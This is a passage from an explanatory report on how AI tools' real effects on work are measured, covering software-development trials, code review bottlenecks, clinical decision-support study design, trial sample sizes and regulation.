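The times were also less reliable than before. Some developers used AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps by themselves, and worked on something else while the agent ran. They found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much. The developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't settle the question either, because people in the first trial believed AI was saving them time when it wasn't. Some also said it made the work take less effort,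 which could be reason enough to want it.

### Code that passes tests but isn't ready to use

The first trial's result surprised experts partly because AI models were already doing well on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An automatic grader runs tests on the AI's code and counts the problem as solved if the code passes. In a real project, a programmer submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the software.

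METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared how often AI-written code passed tests with how often it was ready to merge, using 18 tasks from projects in METR's first trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff inspected 15 of its attempts and judged that none was ready to merge. Even the four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

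The staff estimated that those four would need an average of 26 minutes' more work, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took per task. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that starting from the AI's code would save time, so unfinished code alone can't explain the slowdown in the trial. But the estimates are rough, and a developer who uses AI also has to write the prompt, wait, and sometimes throw the result away.

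In a larger comparison, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

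Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models scored about 24 percentage points higher with the automatic grader than with maintainers. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the software or did not fix the problem.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, because the AI had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later ones may do better. The comparison is strong evidence against assuming that a model with a score of 60% could resolve 60% of a project's problems without further help.

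### More code for the same reviewers

If AI writes more code that still needs checking, the reviewers' time may limit how much a team can finish. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and can review 12. If an AI tool doubles the writing to 20, finished changes will rise only from 10 to 12, unless the team reviews faster or skips some reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

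The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this increase may not have come from AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

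The size of the gain is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random, and productive developers may use AI more because they have more to do. Estimates of a single average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The researchers found little sign that developers were gaming the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, where the projects averaged ten years old.

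The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

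So the company met its target partly by having people check less of the code. It did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings give reason to doubt that quality collapsed, but neither would reveal faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to modify in two years.

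Projects have differed in how they review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such increase, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. A count of merged changes doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read the code.

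### From code to released software

Merged code still has to be released before people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, and measured commits, which are saved sets of changes, and releases, which are versions packaged for use.

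| Tools adopted | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +40% | +10% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | +140% | +30% |
| These and autonomous agents | +180% | No estimate |

The 180% and 30% figures cover different tools, though reports of the study often compare them. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that autonomous agents can't release software directly, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

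Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes, combining them with colleagues' work and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0 would mean not at all. In a simplified version of their model with one human step, let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the human effort that goes into finishing it, and *Y* the finished output, all equal to 1 before AI arrives. If code and human effort matter equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

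Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, *Y* rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, which is the most that extra code alone can add. To raise *Y* further, the team has to do the human part faster or find a way to do without it.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, because a team that releases a new version every month makes 12 a year however much work it puts into each. The researchers therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, and improvements to existing apps.

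### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

A company that can't run a trial may ask its staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, with AI raising it to between 1.4 and 2 times what it would otherwise be. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some low-value tasks quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of their data that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

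METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. It examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value in answer to two questions. It found public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have made their answers more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

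Doctors have made similar mistakes about AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Lobentanzer cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured changes. Microsoft had advertised that its scribe, DAX Copilot, saved an average of five minutes per consultation. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians, DAX Copilot had no significant effect on the time they spent on notes, while a competitor, Nabla, cut that time by 9.5%. Health workers in Kano were also pleased with advice that hardly reduced their errors.

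People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. The programmers who wrote the web server 56% faster thought they had gained about 35%. People have to guess at the gain because they don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI.

### A clearer gain in customer support

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a company that gave its customer support agents an AI assistant at different times, which lets researchers compare agents who have the tool with those still waiting for it. Suppose the agents with the tool go from solving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while those without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 because the product has become easier to use. The tool then accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 extra problems solved an hour, a gain of 15% over the original rate.

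According to Lobentanzer, the average gain in real work was also 15% across 5,172 agents. Most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled agents. The most experienced gained less, and the quality of their work occasionally fell. The tool helped a given agent more with relatively rare problems, which the agent had practised less.

Several features of support work probably made the tool more useful. Many customers have the same problems, so an assistant can often suggest an answer that has worked before, and the customer can soon say whether it worked again. An agent can usually send the answer without a colleague's review, so faster writing leads more directly to finished work than it does in software. The METR developers, by contrast, were experts working on code with many unwritten rules.

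The decisions of doctors, judges and child welfare workers lack some of these features. A judge who decides bail cases 15% faster may not decide them any better, and may not find out for months which decisions were wrong. The result for experienced support agents also matters for any workplace that gives everyone the same assistant, because the average can improve while some people's work gets worse.

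## How can an AI tool be tested as people will use it?

The customer support company could count the problems its agents solved, but hospitals and courts can seldom find out so quickly whether a tool helps. They usually have to start with a controlled study, so it matters how closely that study resembles their actual work.

### Giving participants enough information

Hullman and colleagues say experimenters should call participants' decisions biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. Participants need to know what their choices are, what might happen, how likely each outcome is given what they can see, and how the experimenter will score the result.

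Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, imagine people deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is late. Not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking is the better choice when

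0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q

The participant should book if *q*, the chance of a delay, is below about 36%. Suppose an AI that is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and the participant should not book. If only a tenth are late, the chance is about 31%, and the participant should book despite the AI's prediction. An experimenter who never told participants how often flights are late therefore can't call either choice a mistake.

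When participants do have this information, researchers can look for where they went wrong. Participants may have misjudged how common delays are, misread the screen, given the prediction too much weight, or known the right probability and still chosen badly. A clearer display would help only those who misread the screen.

However, doctors rarely know how accurate a tool is on their own patients, so study participants who are given this information may use the tool better than doctors on a ward would. Researchers could run the study with and without the information to find out how much worse participants do without it.

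### Recording more than acceptance or rejection

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticises clinical studies for treating every use of an AI tool as a choice between accepting and rejecting its advice. Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 500 ml of fluid, the AI recommends 1,000 ml, and the doctor gives 700 ml. A study that records only acceptance or rejection would count this as a rejection. Some researchers instead calculate the weight of advice, the change the doctor made divided by the change the AI recommended, which here is 200/500, or 0.4.

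Even that measure leaves out some of a tool's effects. A wrong diagnosis from the AI may prompt a doctor to order a test that finds the real problem. A doctor may also use the AI's explanation to talk to the patient or justify a decision to a colleague. But advice that seemed helpful in a study may be useless on a ward if it appears after the doctor has ordered the treatment.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write their diagnosis in their own words, as they would for a real patient, and measuring what clinicians do next. Their paper reports no new experiment, but the sepsis experiment described earlier supports their argument, since many physicians who got a bad recommendation chose a plan close to it. Sivaraman and colleagues would still keep measures of reliance, which work well enough when a program gives a yes-or-no label and the doctor has to give one too.

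### Time pressure and realistic error rates

In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025), ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs with an AI's help, one case straight after another. They said that with a real patient they would also consider age, smoking and braces, and would consult an AI mainly about difficult cases.

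Turchi and colleagues cite research suggesting that an uninterrupted run of cases may encourage over-reliance. If so, experiments make people look worse at using AI than they are at work. Most experimenters also ask for an answer before showing the AI's advice, which probably makes people look better. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so researchers can't tell in which direction to correct laboratory results.

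In her thesis, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, Haduong (2025) points out that laboratory studies usually leave out the pressure to perform well. She argues that simple changes to the task and the rewards can make participants more involved and their behaviour more realistic. Researchers planning a study for a clinic could time real consultations and count the interruptions, then give participants the same amount of time and interrupt them as often.

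Realistic error rates are harder to arrange. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, researchers need 10,000 decisions to see how people respond to 200 errors. If they raise the error rate to 25%, they need only 800. They can then put the tool's real accuracy into the formula for team accuracy, *T = a·r + (1 − a)·s*. But this assumes that people catch the same share of errors however rare the errors are, and someone who has seen 98 correct answers in a row may have stopped checking. Researchers could get some idea of whether this happens by having a small group use the tool at its real error rate.

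### Questions that doctors actually ask

Tests can also use questions from real users instead of exam questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) introduces Real-POCQi, a benchmark of 620 questions that US physicians typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, during one week in June 2026. One example is how soon after giving birth a patient with prediabetes should have her blood sugar retested.

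For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared answers from two of four systems without knowing which was which. 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so a system that won 45%, lost 20% and tied the rest would score 25. The researchers repeated the test with questions from HealthBench, an existing benchmark. The table gives the scores for accuracy.

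| | Questions from OpenEvidence | Questions from HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

OpenEvidence won on both sets, and also on usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and ease of checking. But the company helped to plan the study's data collection, emailed and paid the physicians, and collected their answers. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and the one who analysed the data did not know which system was which. The researchers have published the questions, answers and ratings.

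These precautions make it unlikely that anyone biased the analysis. They can't remove the effect of choosing questions from OpenEvidence's own users, who may ask it the kinds of question it answers well. OpenEvidence's lead was smaller on the HealthBench questions. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company contacted completed the study. About half of the graders already had an OpenEvidence account, and its lead was also smaller among those who didn't.

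Feng and colleagues discuss another study, in which general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence, on questions from an organisation's ChatGPT account. In each study, the questions came from people who used the type of tool that did better. This may be a coincidence, since the studies also differed in their graders and scoring. Still, a hospital would be wise to test tools on questions from its own staff.

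Vendors can also allege conflicts of interest in other people's work. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reports that a June 2026 study in Nature Medicine favoured general-purpose models, and that OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an "obvious" conflict of interest.

The ratings have weaknesses unrelated to OpenEvidence. Physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and when its answer was longer, its accuracy score was about zero instead of −21. Specialists may also want different things from an answer than the people asking the question. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 270 million OpenEvidence queries, in which 70% of surgeons' questions were about non-surgical topics. A surgeon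 asking about diabetes may need an explanation that a diabetes specialist would find unnecessary.

Using AI models as graders would be much cheaper, but Feng and colleagues found that they were poor substitutes for physicians. The models' rankings generally had the same system at the top as the physicians' rankings but differed on the others, and GPT-5.5 noticeably favoured its own answers.

Most importantly, the physicians graded answers and did not treat anyone. In the same analysis, 51.9% of queries concerned a specific decision about a patient, but Real-POCQi can't show whether those decisions improved. OpenEvidence accepts that benchmarks have this limit. In TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company reports that a new model answered all 660 questions correctly on a medical exam benchmark, but adds that an answer is good only if it helps a physician make a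 better decision.

### Testing a tool in ordinary work

A silent run, like the one that exposed the file-format fault in the kidney model, is more informative as part of a trial. Researchers can also run the tool for the comparison group without showing its advice to the people making decisions. If the researchers know the right answers, they can tell which of that group's cases the tool would have got wrong. They can then compare decisions made with and without the advice, separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, and replace the invented values of *r* and *s* with measured ones.

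To find out whether people do better with the tool, researchers have to assign it at random. If they assign it patient by patient, a doctor may apply what they learn from its advice to patients in the comparison group. The Wisconsin bail trial may have had a similar problem. Cluster randomisation avoids this by assigning whole groups, such as all the patients of one doctor or one clinic. It measures the effect of making the tool a normal part of someone's work. Doctors in the same building may still pass on what they learn, so randomising whole clinics is safer. But a trial with 16 clinics has only eight with the tool and eight without, and chance differences between them can easily hide the tool's effect.

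If managers insist that everyone gets the tool, researchers can introduce it at different sites in a random order and compare sites that have it with sites still waiting, much as in the customer support study. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. The comparison ends when the last site gets the tool, so the design can't measure effects that take years to appear.

Companies often release tools in stages anyway. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considered this a cheap opportunity to test them that researchers neglect. But the order in which sites get the tool has to be random, or at least unrelated to how well each site would do. If the keenest clinics get it first, the effects of their enthusiasm will look like benefits of the tool.

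After the trial, monitoring can show that a tool's accuracy has changed, but usually not why. To measure accuracy, a hospital needs correct answers that the tool hasn't influenced, for example from a second doctor who examines a random sample of patients without seeing the tool's output. With 400 such cases, the hospital could measure an accuracy of 90% to within about three percentage points. It would then notice a fall to 75% but could easily miss a fall to 88%. Where it is safe, the hospital could also hide the tool's advice in a few random cases to check whether the advice still helps.

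### How many patients a trial needs

Serious harm is rare in most clinics, so a trial that measures it has to be large. Suppose 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome without the tool, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 1.5%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding the difference if it is real. The number of patients needed in each group is

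n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 0.020 and 0.015. The values *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk (in a two-sided test, which looks for a rise as well as a fall) and the 80% power. The result is

n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

This treats every patient as a separate piece of evidence. But patients of the same clinician have something in common, because a careful clinician will tend to have fewer bad outcomes than a careless one. Researchers allow for this by multiplying *n* by the design effect,

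1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of the same clinician's patients. With 90 patients each and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.89, so the trial needs about 20,400 patients in each group.

| Bad outcomes fall from 2.0% to | Patients per group, ignoring clinicians | Patients per group, allowing for clinicians | Clinicians per group |
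|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 | 49 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 1.8% | 73,100 | 138,200 | 1,536 |

The Penda trial, with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, was about the right size to detect the fall in the top row, as its researchers had planned. They would have needed more than four times as many clinicians to detect the fall to 1.5%.

Following more patients per clinician reduces the number of clinicians a trial needs, but only to a limit. The number needed in each group is *n* times the design effect, divided by *m*. As *m* grows, this approaches *n*ρ, which is 108 for a fall to 1.5%. A trial with 50 clinicians in each group would therefore be too small to detect that fall, however many patients each clinician saw.

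Studies of common outcomes need far fewer patients. Detecting a fall in diagnostic errors from 35% to 30% would take about 1,400 patients in each group, before allowing for differences between clinicians. Researchers therefore have a good reason to count errors as well as deaths, as long as they check that the errors matter to patients.

### Measuring how people change as they use a tool

Even a large trial can give misleading results if it ends before people have settled into using the tool. In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi proposed addressing this by comparing people who have had different amounts of experience with a tool by the same date. The percentages in this table are invented.

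| Doctor's experience by month six | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Gets it for the first time | 86% |
| Has had it from the start | 83% |
| Had it for five months, then lost it | 76% |

Getting the tool for the first time raises doctors' accuracy by six points, which is the immediate effect. Doctors who have had it from the start do three points worse than doctors who have just received it, which is the habituation effect. The two add up to a global effect of three points, which is what a hospital would gain in month six from having given everyone the tool. Doctors who lose the tool do four points worse than those who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call this difference the skilling effect, and a negative value suggests that doctors have lost skill. The Polish colonoscopy study was meant to measure the same effect but had no comparison group that never received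 the tool.

An ordinary trial would report only the three-point gain. But the gain started at six points, which suggests that the hospital should find out what went wrong afterwards. Doctors may have become too trusting of the tool or started to ignore its advice, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. If the tool instead does harm at first but helps later, it would make more sense to train doctors before they use it on patients.

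Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Researchers randomly assign people to different schedules. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start with it and lose it at different times, and some start without it and receive it at different times. A trial divided into 12 periods has 24 such schedules, so it needs at least 24 people, one on each, and a useful trial would need many more.

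Randomising case by case, as in the Wisconsin bail trial, can give a biased result when using a tool changes people's habits. Suppose a tool improves doctors' decisions by six points at first, but over-reliance gradually removes four of those points if they use it constantly. If doctors see its advice in only half of their cases, they may lose only two points. The measured gain would then be four points, although a hospital that used the tool for every case would gain only two.

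The stepped double wedge avoids this bias, but it estimates the global effect less precisely because each estimate uses only some participants. Wang and Baiocchi accept that in a trial with few participants, it may be better to give the tool to half of them throughout. They support their proposal with mathematics and simulations, so it still needs to be tested in a real hospital. It also assumes that participants don't influence one another and that the tool stays the same during the trial, but language models often change.

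### What goes wrong in uplift studies

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. The research organisation RAND led the project, and the results were published in March 2026. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence that certain problems occur than of how common they are.

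One problem is that models change during a study. An expert noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the study gets an update at the same time, the comparison between the two groups is still fair, but the results cover more than one version of the product. If people have different versions at the same time, it is hard to say what the study has measured. Developers could prevent this by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version.

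People in the comparison group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In a drug trial, they usually can't get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Suppose 20% of people complete a task without AI and 40% with it. If 30% of the comparison group secretly use AI, that group's success rate rises to 26%, and the apparent gain shrinks from 20 points to 14. Researchers can lend participants laptops that block AI websites. After the study, they can also promise not to penalize people who admit to using AI, and then exclude those people's data. But the people left in the comparison group may be unusually likely to follow rules.

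Participants' skill with AI affects the results too. One expert expected complete beginners to show little benefit, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can train participants first, as in the virus-laboratory study, or make sure both groups have equal numbers of skilled users. The right choice of participants depends on the study's purpose. A company about to give its staff a chatbot needs to know how they will do now, while a government worried about misuse needs to know what people will manage in two years. A study of today's beginners may falsely reassure that government.

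Participants also know whether they have the AI tool, so their expectations may change how hard they try. Researchers can at least keep the people who score the work from knowing which participants had the tool.

Many of these studies are also small. The 16 that the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size, split evenly into two groups, has 80% power to detect a rise in success from 20% to about 45%. Detecting a rise to 30% would take about 290 people in each group, so a typical study could miss an important improvement.

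### Do slow trials judge outdated tools?

Developers can release several models in the time it takes to run one trial. OpenAI made this objection to the UK trial of chatbots for the public, and it applies to most of the trials of language models described so far. To repeat a study with the latest model, researchers would have to recruit new participants each time, as one of the RAND interviewees explained.

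The objection is stronger when the old model's mistakes caused the result than when users caused it, as when people in the UK trial left out symptoms or didn't recognise the right suggestion.

If a tool chooses from a fixed set of labels, a hospital can check how much an old trial still applies by running the old and new versions on the same cases. If they give the same label in 97% of cases, and doctors respond to a given label as they did before, the accuracy of the doctors and tool together can change by at most three percentage points. The hospital could also keep using the version from the trial until it has tested the new one. Neither approach works well for a chatbot, which words every answer differently and may run on a company's servers.

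Another answer is to make human studies faster. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, which plans to maintain large online panels of people who try commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. Organisations would share this "testing sandbox" instead of each building their own. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into regular measures of how useful and how frustrating each system is.

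Schwartz and Waters focus on user entropy, their term for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work. Benchmarks leave out this variety, and a study at a single workplace covers only a little of it. They compare benchmarks to laboratory tests of a drug, and want AI testing to be more like the monitoring that finds side effects once thousands of people are taking the drug.

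A standing panel would be quicker than recruiting new people for every model, and giving it the same tasks each time could show whether newer models help users more. But the participants would be doing sample tasks online rather than working at their jobs, and FRAME would use stand-in tasks for high-stakes risks so that nobody comes to harm. Researchers would still need to check that its measures predict results in real workplaces, especially since proxy tasks have given misleading results before. Sponsors would also pay for the evaluations, so unless FRAME publishes results they dislike, readers will have the same doubts they might have about OpenEvidence's part in Real-POCQi. The paper describes a plan and doesn't yet show that FRAME can combine speed with realism.

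### What current rules require

Two guidelines set out what medical researchers should report when they test an AI tool, though neither requires them to run a trial. DECIDE-AI, by Vasey and colleagues, covers small early studies. It asks researchers to describe the users and their training, and how often and why users departed from the tool's advice. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised trials. Researchers have to state which version of the AI they tested, what skills its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions and what errors it made. They also have to explain how they handled poor or missing inputs, so a trial of the Thai eye program would have to account for the photographs the program rejected.

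The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems with "high-risk" uses, which include many in medicine, welfare and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, staying alert to over-reliance and overriding them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Developers must also collect data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. The Act doesn't specify a trial to show that overseers catch errors, so a company could provide an override button and training without knowing whether either works.

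The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as decisions about welfare benefits. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

The US FDA can authorise an AI device without a trial showing that patients do better with it. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledged that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The request did not create any new duties.

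Some software that advises health professionals falls outside the FDA's device rules. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely on it. A trial could measure whether professionals actually do this, and the experiments with explanations give little reason to assume they do.
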